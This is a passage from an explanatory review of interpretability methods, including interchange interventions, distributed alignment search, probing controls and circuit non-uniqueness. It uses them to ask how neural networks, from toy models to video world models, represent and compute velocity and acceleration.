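Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this check can reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, removing the cancelled part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Interchanging with these weights moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5.

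The result depends on whether the remaining direction is rescaled to length 1, which Makelov and colleagues' description of the check implies:

| Change in output, from 1 | Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | Misleading direction, (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Original interchange | 4 | 4 |
| After the check, without rescaling | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| After the check, with rescaling | 4 | 4 |

In this network, the check can't tell the good direction from the misleading one. The good direction does worse without rescaling, and both pass with rescaling. Rescaling removes the loss here, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss larger.

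Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this small network, because rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions. They argue that it is real in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time, and they read this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in the model's preference between answers, because several components contribute to the answer and one may shift the preference substantially without reversing it. If such effects are real, Wu and colleagues would count them as discoveries about latent structure, not illusions. But a researcher asking what the network normally does learns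 most from comparing the learned direction with the whole activation. If swapping the whole MLP activation has almost the opposite effect to swapping the direction, there is little reason to conclude that the network uses the MLP to carry the variable.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns that comparison into a general test. It proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of swapping all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if the remaining parts change the output in the opposite direction.

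Network B from the previous section shows how easily this happens. It stores a ball's last two positions and outputs twice the latest minus the one before. Take a base of (5, 3), with an output of 7, and a source of (10, 6), with an output of 14:

- Swapping both positions raises the output by 7.
- Swapping only the latest position raises it by 10.
- Swapping only the earlier position lowers it by 3.

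No single direction can raise the output by more than about 10.02. A search that rewards larger effects will move towards that maximum, even though the real difference between the two inputs changes the output by only 7.

When researchers use distributed alignment search (DAS) on language models, they often train it to produce larger effects. On the CausalGym benchmark, its median score is two to three times that of swapping the whole activation. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction just before the output to change the predicted sentiment of a film review. Intervening on that direction moved the prediction 2.98 times as far as replacing the entire review did. Across fourteen models, training the search to match the effect of replacing the input, instead of rewarding larger effects, brought the two effects close together.

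They recommend first measuring the effect of the whole swap, alone and together with another part of the same layer, and reporting the learned direction's effect as a multiple of it. If the whole swap does nothing, an effect from the learned direction shouldn't count as evidence that the network uses that location. They also repeat the edit with attention frozen at its original values. For one word in the film review, the learned direction's effect was 8.5 times that of the whole swap, and freezing attention removed 89% of it. The direction had apparently made the model attend to that word more than it normally would.

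This test measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is right. The misleading direction in the three-unit network passes because its effect is exactly the same as that of the whole swap. Having a larger effect than the whole swap doesn't prove that a direction is useless either, since the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept does so (140.7% against 123.6%).

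For velocity, the comparison is more informative when the base and source balls have the same current position but different velocities. Swapping the whole layer should then change the prediction by exactly the amount the velocity difference implies, provided that nothing else reaches the output. In network B, this swap gives the correct change without any search or fitted probe, so comparing it with the probe edit would show that editing along the probe's direction overshoots.

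### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a few further assumptions, that if any reversible function can replace the rotation in DAS, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, and that for each possible output, every layer can hold some activation that leads to it.

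The reason is that when an activation completely identifies its input, a flexible map can act like a lookup table. For each combination of base and source, the map can send the mixed coordinates to an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The match then reflects information about the network and the task encoded in the map, and may not reflect how the network computes its answer.

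Their experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. On a task that asks whether two pairs of objects match in the same way, flexible maps gave the predicted answer for over 80% of interventions on networks with random weights. On the task with repeated names, flexible maps reached 100% for randomly initialised Pythia language models and also worked well on small trained models that couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only in a fully trained model.

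Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. The map may be extremely overfitted, and researchers might not be able to learn it from limited data or use it on new inputs. Overfitting doesn't explain the experimental results, though, because the researchers scored the maps on held-out data. Flexible maps also didn't fit every hypothesis. For an algorithm that simply copies the first object, accuracy stayed at about 50%, which the researchers attribute to a map that was still too small.

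A researcher who uses a nonlinear map to find velocity should therefore run the same search on untrained networks, and for a hypothesis known to be false, such as that the output is the position plus the square of the velocity. If those searches also succeed on new trajectories, the map is so flexible that its success is little evidence that the network uses velocity. The invertible linear map that corrected network B is far less flexible, but it needs the same controls.

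## Identifying how a network computes a derivative

Suppose the ball researcher's edits work, so the network uses velocity. To explain how the network computes it, the researcher still has to find which parts bring the earlier positions together with the latest one, where the network subtracts one from the other, and which later weights use the result. In some networks, the subtraction has no definite location.

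### Two positions, or a position and a velocity?

Networks B and C in the toy examples gave the same outputs, although B stored two positions and C stored a position and a difference. A general rule about linear layers explains why. Suppose a layer holds h and the next one multiplies it by V. For any invertible matrix T, we can make the first layer hold Th and the second multiply by VT⁻¹, and the output is still

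(VT⁻¹)(Th) = Vh

B and C differ by one such T.

At the level of individual units, C computes velocity in its first layer and B doesn't. But probes and distributed alignment search let any direction in a layer count as a variable, and by that standard both layers hold the velocity and the two positions. Nothing in a purely linear computation makes the units more important than other directions.

Training may still lead to one arrangement rather than another. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) explains that many internal configurations of a linear network compute the same function, but penalising large weights during training makes the configuration unique to the function. In our example, the squared weights add up to 7 in B and 5 in C. The smallest possible total is about 4.47, for a network whose hidden layer varies in only one direction and holds a multiple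 of the prediction, 2x_t − x_{t−1}. The penalty would therefore push training towards a network that stores neither the two positions nor the velocity.

A bottleneck can show that the network has computed the derivative by that point, if it discards the separate positions. Suppose everything that reaches the output passes through one unit, which holds x_t − x_{t−1}. For the sine wave with samples 0.1 seconds apart, a probe on that unit scores 0.998 for velocity but only 0.0025 for the latest position. Later layers can't subtract two positions that they can't recover, so the subtraction must happen at this unit or before it. This inference depends on the low position score, which should be checked with a nonlinear probe because a linear probe can miss information that is present.

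A layer's width doesn't show what the layer holds, because training doesn't always make good use of a narrow layer. Duthé and colleagues gave a one-layer transformer five successive readings from a single point in a simulated reaction–diffusion system. The system's long-term state has two dimensions, but networks with three internal numbers did best. Networks with only two varied widely in accuracy between training runs, and in one of them the activations collapsed onto a narrow curve.

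Applying a nonlinear function to the difference also determines where the subtraction happens. Suppose two units hold ReLU(x_t − x_{t−1}) and ReLU(x_{t−1} − x_t). Their sum is the distance the ball has just covered. If the network had applied ReLU to each position separately, no weighted sum of the results could give that distance for every pair of positions, so the subtraction must come before the ReLU. Each of these units should stay unchanged when all the positions shift by the same amount, and should switch on or off when the ball reverses direction. But if later layers only subtract the second unit from the first, the result is x_t − x_{t−1} again, and it is again unclear where the subtraction happens.

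In a transformer, the output of a single component, such as one MLP sublayer, may also carry the difference while other components carry the position. We can test this by swapping only that output between runs. The swap should leave the prediction unchanged when the two balls have the same velocity but different positions, and should shift it by the full difference between the two runs' predictions when they have the same position but different velocities. A component that carried only the earlier position would fail the first test.

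### Nudging one past input at a time

A unit's impulse response shows how it combines the samples. To measure the response, we add a small amount ε to one past position, leave the others unchanged, and divide the change in the unit's activation by ε. A unit that computes the two-point difference has a response of +1/Δ to the latest position, −1/Δ to the one before, and 0 to anything older.

Other patterns of response also give velocity. Let g_k be the response to the position k steps ago. For an estimate that is a weighted sum of positions to be right for every ball at constant velocity, the responses must satisfy

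Σ g_k = 0 and Σ g_k·(−kΔ) = 1

The first condition means that moving the whole trajectory sideways does not change the estimate. The second means that the estimate rises by 1 when the velocity rises by 1. The table below lists four methods that satisfy both conditions, with Δ = 0.1 seconds. The last column gives each method's estimate for a ball with a velocity of 3 metres per second and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared.

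| Method | x_t | x_{t−1} | x_{t−2} | x_{t−3} | x_{t−4} | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-point difference | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Three-point difference | 15 | −20 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Latest minus the average of five, rescaled | 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2.7 |
| Slope of the best line through five | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2.6 |

If every ball in the dataset moves at constant velocity and there is no noise, a probe scores 1 whichever method the network uses. The accelerating ball distinguishes the methods because they give different results for it. In general, we can test which method a network uses by finding inputs on which the candidate methods disagree and checking which one the network matches.

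Transformers are well suited to the third method. Duthé and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to predict a Van der Pol oscillator (a system that settles into a steady, slightly lopsided oscillation) from five past positions. Without information about the order of the positions, the attention head weighted all five almost equally. The latest position also reached the output layers by a direct path, so the network could get a rate of change by subtracting the average from it. As expected, the activation took two values at the same position, depending on whether the oscillator was moving up or down.

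The response is most informative when we measure it on a component that later nonlinear layers take as input. If we measure it on a velocity probe's prediction instead, the probe may be doing the subtraction. In network B, for example, the probe's prediction responds with +1 and −1 to the two positions, although neither unit does. Measuring the response on the network's final output doesn't distinguish B from C, because their outputs respond identically.

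In a nonlinear network, the responses can also change from one trajectory to the next, so the researcher should measure them on many trajectories. A pattern that stays the same across them suggests a fixed filter. If the pattern changes with the frequency of a sine wave, the network may be estimating the frequency from the earlier samples. Moving one sample puts a kink in the trajectory that a real ball's path wouldn't have, so it helps to confirm the result with natural changes, such as making the whole trajectory steeper.

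Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, made natural changes like this to the inputs of nine pretrained forecasting networks. They generated pairs of series with the same noise but a different value of one parameter, such as the slope of a trend or the frequency of an oscillation. They compared the change in each network's forecast with the change in the true future. In 42 of 63 combinations of network and parameter, linear probes recovered the parameter more than 95% as well as a reference estimator that was given the type of series. But the median forecast response was 0.46 of the reference forecaster's, and three networks' forecasts moved the wrong way when the slope changed.

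Yang and colleagues produced the right forecasts by editing the hidden states directly, so the later layers could respond to the edits. But changing the slope in the input mostly moved the hidden states in directions other than the edited one. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the network normally uses the edited direction to compute its forecast, so it's worth testing the effects of both edits and input changes.

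### Changing the time step

A network trained at a single sampling rate may store distance per step instead of velocity. At a fixed rate, the two differ only by a constant factor. For example, a ball moving at 2 metres per second moves 0.2 metres per step when samples are 0.1 seconds apart, and a probe fitted at that spacing correctly gives 2. When samples are 0.2 seconds apart, the ball moves 0.4 metres per step. If the network stores distance per step, the same probe would now give 4, but the network would still predict the next sample correctly, because 2x_t − x_{t−1} is right at any spacing.

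Some tasks require the network to account for the spacing. For example, it might receive the spacing as an input and have to predict the ball's position exactly 0.1 seconds later. To do this, it has to divide by the spacing at some point, which a linear layer can't do. If the probe's reading stays at 2 for every spacing, the network has done that division before the probed layer.

### Following the samples through a transformer

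In a transformer, attention has to move information about the earlier samples to the latest position. To find where this happens, we can fit a probe at each layer that predicts x_{t−1} from the activation at the latest position. A sharp rise in the probe's score shows the layer where information about that sample arrives.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023) used probes in this way in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*. In one of their tasks, each state in a series depended on several earlier ones through a fixed nonlinear function and a set of weights that changed from series to series. The probes identified which earlier inputs the network had copied to the current position.

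They also tested how the upper layers used the lower layers' output. In a related task with labelled examples, they detached the upper layers and gave them ordinary linear regression problems through a newly trained input layer. The upper layers solved these almost as well as possible, which suggests that they run a general regression on whatever input they receive, though the new input layer may have contributed slightly. A similar experiment on the ball network would feed velocities directly into the later layers to test whether they can use velocities that the earlier layers did not compute.

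Finding that a sample has arrived doesn't show that the network subtracts it. The weights can show this. Let e be the direction in which each position stores its own sample, r the direction that later layers read as velocity, and W the matrix that the attention head applies to what it fetches. If the head attends only to the previous position, and nothing else contributes along r, the reading is

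(r·e)x_t + (r·We)x_{t−1}

With samples 0.1 seconds apart, we expect the first bracket to be 10 and the second to be −10. If both are positive, the network is averaging the samples along this direction, not subtracting them. Cutting the head's attention to the previous sample should remove the second term, and the velocity reading should become a multiple of the current position.

Sometimes we can work out which weights would solve the task before inspecting the network. For the stiff spring in Duthé and colleagues' experiments, the next position is −0.4352 times the latest position minus 0.9802 times the one before. A single attention head can compute this by using attention weights of 31% and 69% for the two positions and multiplying the weighted sum by −1.415. A network with those weights predicts the motion without computing a velocity.

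### Three ways to predict an oscillator

In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) made an early attempt to distinguish between rival methods a trained network might use. They trained transformers to predict the next position and velocity of a weight on a spring from a series of earlier ones. Because velocity was an input, the study can't show how a network computes a derivative from positions. It examined how a network predicts the next state, but the same reasoning would apply to computing a derivative.

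Each candidate method has an intermediate, a quantity that the method needs but that is neither an input nor an output. Kantamneni and colleagues proposed four criteria for deciding whether a network uses the method:

1. A probe can recover the intermediate from the hidden states.
2. Networks that encode the intermediate better also predict better.
3. The intermediate explains almost all the variance of some hidden state, as measured by a reverse probe.
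4. Changing the intermediate inside the network changes the output as the method predicts.

They call the third criterion weak causal evidence, arguing that a network is unlikely to devote a hidden state to something it doesn't use. But a reverse probe is still a regression, and it can also score well on untrained networks. Only the fourth criterion involves an intervention.

They first tried the criteria on a simpler task. Each series had its own multiplier w, and the network received several pairs of x and y = wx before predicting y for a new x. Getting an undamped oscillator's acceleration from its position is the same calculation, with w = −ω². They trained 25 transformers, with one to five layers and between 2 and 32 numbers in each hidden state. The larger networks often encoded w linearly, many of the smaller ones didn't encode it, and a few appeared to encode its square.

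When Kantamneni and colleagues set w to 0.5 inside the 25 networks, the outputs matched the new value in only 4. The edit partly worked in 5 others and failed in 16. In networks that encoded the square of w, some outputs behaved as if w were −0.5, which has the same square.

Given one pair (x₁, y₁) and a new x₂, a network can solve this task by computing w = y₁/x₁ and multiplying it by x₂. It can also compute x₂/x₁ and multiply that by y₁, which gives the same answer without computing w. Kantamneni and colleagues use this example to explain why a network that does the task perfectly might not encode w.

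For the oscillator, they wrote the state as s = (x, v), so that its rate of change is As, where A is a 2 × 2 matrix containing the frequency and the damping. They then compared three standard methods for calculating the next state:

- The linear multistep method adds up several past states and their rates of change, with fixed weights. Its intermediate is AΔt.
- The Taylor expansion starts from the latest state and adds corrections for higher and higher derivatives. Its intermediates are powers of AΔt, and they tested the third power.
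- The matrix exponential multiplies the latest state by e^{AΔt}, which gives the next state exactly.

For example, if ω = 1 and a weight starts at rest at x = 1, a Taylor expansion up to the third power is within 0.00001 of the exact answer after 0.1 seconds. After half a cycle, the weight should be at rest at x = −1, but the expansion puts it at −3.9 with a velocity of 2.0. The time steps in the training data ranged from 0 to a full cycle, so a network that used a short expansion would often have been badly wrong.

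The matrix exponential did best on all four criteria:

| | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe R² | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Best reverse R² | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that beat guessing after the intervention | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

For the last row, they used the reverse probe to construct a hidden state from the intermediate alone, and replaced the real one with it. "Guessing" here means always predicting the average, which is easy to beat, but the errors were about ten times smaller for the matrix exponential than for the other methods. They also changed the time step or the frequency before constructing the hidden state to check whether the predictions changed to match, and the matrix exponential again did best.

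The other two methods also scored fairly well, so a researcher who had tested only the Taylor expansion might have concluded that the networks used it. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built artificial hidden states from only e^{AΔt}. Probes and reverse probes for the other two methods' intermediates scored about as well on these states as on the real networks, so those methods' scores could be by-products of the matrix exponential. The check would be more convincing if artificial states built from the other two methods failed to reproduce the matrix exponential's scores.

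There are also reasons to be cautious about the best-scoring intermediate. All three intermediates depend on the same two numbers, the frequency and the time step, so the comparison mostly tests which functions of those numbers the hidden states encode linearly. The matrix exponential's reverse probe also has an extra predictor, because the matrix has three linearly independent entries while the other intermediates have two each.

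Even if a network holds e^{AΔt}, it may not have computed an exponential. Two successive steps are usually enough to solve for the matrix that takes one state to the next, and that matrix equals e^{AΔt} however the network finds it. A network could get it by regression on the earlier states without representing AΔt. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the networks probably use the matrix exponential, but they don't rule out that the networks also use other methods.

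The evidence was much weaker for a damped oscillator. The best probe scores fell to 0.51, 0.25 and 0.54, and the best reverse scores to 0.15, 0.11 and 0.16. Even together, the three intermediates explained less than a quarter of the variance in the hidden states. The networks may have used a method that wasn't on the list. Damping also makes the motion die away, so less precise methods may have been good enough. It also gives the matrices more varying entries to encode. Transformers trained on damped motion that still oscillates could also predict motion with so much damping that it doesn't oscillate, which suggests a general method. Regression on the earlier states would also explain this result, because a fixed matrix governs both kinds of motion.

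### Force or ellipse?

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa, Chang and colleagues, reports that a transformer predicted the orbits of planets accurately without learning Newton's laws. The law of gravitation that best described its behaviour differed between subsets of the data.

In the follow-up study *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) varied how many past positions the network could use. They also replaced the original study's 7,000 bins per coordinate with continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training. With two past positions, linear probes recovered the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.999 and the shape of the orbit with an R² of about 0.9. With 100 positions, the scores were about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the orbit. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two-position network calculates forces, as Newton did,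 and the 100-position network fits an ellipse, as Kepler did.

The gravitational force on a planet depends only on where the planet is now, which the network receives as an input. The network can therefore compute the force without comparing positions at different times, so this result doesn't show that it computes a second derivative, even though force divided by mass is acceleration. Probing an untrained network given the same two positions would show how much of the 0.999 came from training.

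Liu and colleagues relied on probes, and even the quantity that scored lower reached 0.9, so their results don't rule out either method. A sharper test would be to give the planet a sudden push halfway through the series. Given two positions after the push, a network that calculates forces should predict the new orbit correctly, while one that fits an ellipse to the whole series should stay wrong for much longer.

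### Forecasting from past samples directly

Networks that receive only positions may not need a velocity. By Takens' theorem, a series of past samples of a single variable usually determines the full state of a system, up to a smooth change of coordinates. If the system's long-term motion has d dimensions, 2d + 1 samples are enough. Such a list of samples, called a delay embedding, is the nonlinear counterpart of network B, since it keeps past positions instead of the usual position and velocity.

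Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024), in *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, tested whether trained networks build such embeddings. They used the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos with three variables, x, y and z, and trained one-layer networks to predict the next value of x from noisy past values. Then they probed for the other two variables, which the networks had never received. Here the probes are partly probes for a derivative, because the Lorenz equations imply that

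y = x + (dx/dt)/10

A probe with access to x therefore needs only the rate of change of x to recover y. Recovering z is harder because it also requires the rate of change of y and a division by x.

Transformers and state-space models (networks that update a fixed-size memory at each step) both learned embeddings from which probes could recover the hidden variables. The state-space models did better even before training. This fits the earlier result about random weights, since a state-space model's memory already mixes past inputs together linearly. The more accurately a probe could recover the hidden variables from a network, the better the network predicted, with a correlation of 0.76 for nonlinear probes and 0.56 for linear probes. These results don't show whether the networks had computed derivatives or just kept the samples, because probes can convert one into the other.

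Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, address that question more directly. They distinguish forecasters that approximate time derivatives from those that approximate a transfer operator, which gives the probability of moving from any state to any other in one step. A transfer-operator forecaster can find earlier moments that resembled the present and count what happened next. For each of 100 pairs of systems, they trained small two-layer transformers on one system and tested them on the other.

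Several results favoured the transfer operator. The number of past samples that the forecasts depended on grew in proportion to the dimension of the new system, as expected from Takens' theorem. The error in the networks' long-run statistics was roughly inversely proportional to the input's length, as it would be for a network that counts transitions. The transition probabilities implied by the forecasts also had nearly the same dominant timescales as the real system. But most of this evidence comes from the networks' outputs, and a good derivative-based forecaster would have the right timescales too. The inputs were also rounded into discrete bins, like words in a vocabulary, which makes it easier to count transitions and harder to subtract positions. A transformer that receives continuous positions might work differently.

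### Can more than one explanation be right?

So far the choice has been between a few methods, but many more explanations may fit a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many can pass the usual tests. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. When they ran every possible sub-network on its own, 85 got every answer right. Each of these had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates.

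They also started with two algorithms for XOR and then searched the network for places that matched them. They found 159 matches that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm. When they repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five units, the median number of sub-network interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but didn't bring it down to one.

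Some of these explanations exist because the criteria are lenient. A sub-network qualifies if it gives the right answers on its own, even if the full network relies partly on something else. The problem also occurs in larger networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different parts but interchangeable behaviour in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero also led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with ones from other inputs.

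A realist would reply that the network computes its answer in one particular way, and that we need stricter tests to find it. Every weight is available, and researchers can measure the effect of any part on any other. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, since another explanation that needs one extra unit isn't obviously wrong.

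The pragmatic reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets us change it. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have long accepted multiple explanations of the same phenomena. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, an engineer who wants to correct a network's velocity estimate may not care which of two explanations is true if both lead to the same edit.

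The pragmatic reply works best when the explanations agree on every experiment anyone might run, but often they don't. Suppose one explanation says the ball network subtracts the last two positions, and another says it fits a line through the last five. Both predict the network's behaviour on balls at constant velocity, but an engineer who relied on the wrong one would mispredict its behaviour when a ball accelerated. Here the realist is right to insist on more tests, and measuring the impulse response would distinguish the two explanations in a few minutes.

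We can describe network B as storing either two positions or a position and a velocity. Both descriptions make the same predictions about every input and every edit, as long as we translate the edit from one set of coordinates to the other. Stricter tests can't show which pair the network "really" stores, so a researcher may as well report both descriptions, along with the matrix that converts between them.

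## Velocity and acceleration probes in video models, world models and motor cortex

Published studies of velocity and acceleration rarely include all the checks described so far, so readers often have to work out which of the four claims the evidence supports. The answer depends largely on how much of the motion the network received.

### One frame, three frames or a whole clip

A single video frame shows an object's position but not its velocity. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured how much this matters, using videos of a simulated pole on a cart. They trained two world models, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, and fitted nonlinear probes for velocity to the models' internal states. With three frames of input, the probes' errors were about 11% for TD-MPC2 and 10% for LeWM, relative to the error of a probe fitted to shuffled targets. With one frame, both rose to about 130%.

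Many studies use longer clips, in which even rough positions give an accurate velocity. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, each clip shows a ball rolling in one of eight directions at 1 to 7 metres per second, and lasts 16 frames at 24 frames per second. If each frame gave the ball's position with an error of 10 centimetres, a third of the ball's radius, the best linear filter would recover horizontal velocity with an R² of about 0.46 from two frames and 0.998 from all sixteen.

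Researchers often average activations over a whole clip before fitting a probe. The probe can then recover velocity from activations that encode only position, even if no part of the network has compared two frames. If a ball starts at x₀ and moves at constant velocity v₀ for T seconds, its average position is x₀ + v₀T/2. Suppose starting positions have a standard deviation of 1 metre, velocities vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, and clips last 4 seconds. A probe that receives only the average position then recovers velocity with an R² of 0.8. If it also receives the starting position, R² is 1.

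A probe that receives the frames separately can compare them itself. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) probed video networks for whether events were physically plausible. On one benchmark, they counted a pair of similar videos as correct only if the probe judged both correctly. For V-JEPA, a linear probe on averaged activations got 47.5% of pairs right, and a probe that could relate different moments got 95.0%.

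### Early signals of speed and acceleration

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* probed V-JEPA 2, which was trained to predict the activations of hidden parts of a video, and VideoMAE-v2, which was trained to fill in missing pixels. Linear probes on averaged activations recovered speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but recovered direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the layers. The study doesn't compare these scores with those from an untrained network or a regression on the pixels.

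A probe might read speed well even from an untrained network. The ball is 60 centimetres wide, and between frames it moves 4 centimetres at the lowest speed and 29 at the highest. The area of the picture that changes therefore grows with speed, whichever way the ball rolls. V-JEPA 2 processes two frames at a time, so even random nonlinear units could respond to that change. Averaging over the picture would preserve the total amount of change but lose much of the information about direction. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why speed appears before direction. The fastest balls also travel 4.4 metres on a floor 8 metres wide, so some roll past its edge before the clip ends, which is another clue to their speed.

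The acceleration result has a more serious problem, because acceleration in these clips was a fixed multiple of average speed. Every accelerating ball started at rest and moved under a constant force, so its average speed was aT/2, where a is its acceleration and T is the clip length, which was the same for all clips. A network that represented only average speed would give the same result, so the study's conclusion that the networks obtain acceleration without an explicit velocity state doesn't follow. To separate the two, a researcher could include balls that speed up from 2 to 6 metres per second and others that slow down from 6 to 2.

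The scores were also much lower in busier scenes. On CLEVRER, whose videos show several objects moving and colliding, R² for individual objects' velocities stayed below 0.4.

### One velocity per clip, or one per moment

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied the video generators WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B. All three are diffusion models, which produce a video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To get activations for an existing video, the researchers ran this process backwards and recorded the activations halfway through.

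Esmati and colleagues tested velocity with clips of a single ball flying through a simulated two-dimensional world with gravity. A linear regression on the best layer recovered the ball's initial position with an R² of about 1.00 in all three networks. For initial velocity, R² was 0.88 in WAN and at least 0.99 in the other two. These networks received the whole clip, so the argument about average position applies, since gravity only shifts the average height by a constant. The paper reports no input or untrained baseline for these regressions, so they show only that initial velocity is decodable.

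They did check the input for another target, physical plausibility. Linear probes on the compressed video that the generators work from scored 50%, no better than guessing, while probes inside WAN averaged 81%. The same check for velocity would show how much the generators improved on what a probe can already read from the input.

*RigidBench* set a harder test for a larger relative of WAN, Wan 2.2, by probing for each object's velocity at each moment. It used 5,000 simulated clips of objects falling, bouncing and colliding. The researchers added noise to the compressed videos, ran them through the network, and averaged the activations over the patches that covered one object during a period of up to four frames. They fitted probes at 30 layers and five noise levels, keeping each video entirely in the training, validation or test set:

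| Target | Linear probe: average R² | Linear probe: best R² | Nonlinear probe: average R² | Nonlinear probe: best R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.709 | 0.772 | 0.879 | 0.926 |
| Velocity | −14.958 | −1.497 | −0.010 | 0.278 |
| Acceleration | −0.001 | 0.353 | 0.149 | 0.493 |

These results are compatible with the 0.88 for WAN. The initial velocity of a lone ball is one number for the whole clip, and information about it can come from any frame. In *RigidBench*, the network had to bring information from other moments to the probed patches. If its only position estimates were as imprecise as the linear readings in the table, subtracting one from another would leave mostly error unless the errors cancelled.

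How researchers obtain the activations may also affect probe results. When Esmati and colleagues ran WAN backwards in 20 steps instead of 100, their plausibility probe's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.57, although the reconstructed videos still looked good. *RigidBench* added random noise directly, which may have weakened some signals.

*RigidBench* concludes that position is much easier to recover from Wan 2.2 than motion is. The nonlinear scores fit that conclusion, but the linear velocity scores suggest that something went wrong with the probe. An uninformative layer should score about 0, because a probe can always predict the mean, and the same fitting procedure scored −0.006 on shuffled position labels. An R² of −15 means the mean squared error was 16 times the variance of the velocities. Poor optimisation, overfitting or a velocity component that hardly varied in the test clips could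 each have caused this. A ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty, scored separately for each component, would be a better test of whether velocity is linearly decodable.

The comparison with random weights covers position and contact between objects, but not velocity. A linear probe for position scored 0.388 on the untrained network and 0.709 on the trained one, so training made position easier to decode. Nonlinear probes scored 0.769 and 0.878.

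### What the video interventions measured

*RigidBench* also removed the directions that its position probes had found, about 34 of 3,072 on average. This raised Wan 2.2's denoising loss by 0.602. Removing other components with the same total variance raised it by 0.023, and removing random directions raised it by 0.012. So the model depends on something in the position directions, but the experiment doesn't test whether it uses velocity.

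To edit the direction of motion in V-JEPA 2, the researchers changed the activations along the directions found by 20 successive probes. They then fitted a new probe to other videos, and its reading of the edited activations was within 12 degrees of the target on average, compared with 83 degrees before the edit. But this result is a probe's reading, not an output of the network. An edit that changes most of the linearly readable information about direction of motion should change a new linear probe's reading even if later layers don't use that information. Passing the edited activations to V-JEPA 2's predictor, which learned to fill in hidden activations, would test whether the network uses them.

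In the same study, blocking attention between nearby patches in the layers where direction emerges reduced the probe's R² from 0.97 to 0.14, while the network's accuracy at recognising still images fell only from 33.7% to 33.1%. Blocking attention at the same short range only in space left R² at 0.95, and blocking it only in time left R² at 0.94. These results begin to identify the parts that compute direction, but the study hasn't shown that the network uses direction.

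To test which layers influence plausibility, Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time while the network generated a video, then scored the video with their plausibility probe. In WAN, the probe read plausibility best at block 22 of 30, but noise harmed plausibility most around blocks 3 to 5. Early blocks also had the largest effects in CogVideoX. In LTX, both early and late blocks had larger effects than the middle blocks, where the probe did best.

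A researcher who intervened only at the most readable layer would therefore have missed the most influential ones. The early layers may compute the physics, or noise added there may spoil the whole video because it passes through every later layer. Comparing the loss of plausibility with the loss of general image quality would help distinguish these explanations.

### A bound that connects prediction with probing

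The best theoretical case for linear probes on changes of state comes from Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They consider networks that predict the next state by adding an update to the current one:

x̂_{t+1} = x_t + g(h_t)

Here g is the part of the network that turns the activation h into an update. For a moving ball, an accurate update is the distance the ball will cover in the next time step, which is its average velocity multiplied by the length of the step. If g is linear, it is itself a linear probe for that distance, and its error equals the network's prediction error. So if a network with a linear g predicts well, a linear probe for velocity on h must also do well.

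Internò and colleagues extend this to the change Δs in any smooth function s of the state. For the best fixed linear probe W, they give the bound

E|Wh − Δs|² ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + O(Δt⁴)

where ε is the network's mean squared prediction error and Var(x) is the spread of the states. K limits how quickly the slope of s can change from one state to another, and is 0 if s is a linear function of the state. C₁ and C₂ are constants, and the last term shrinks rapidly as the time step gets shorter.

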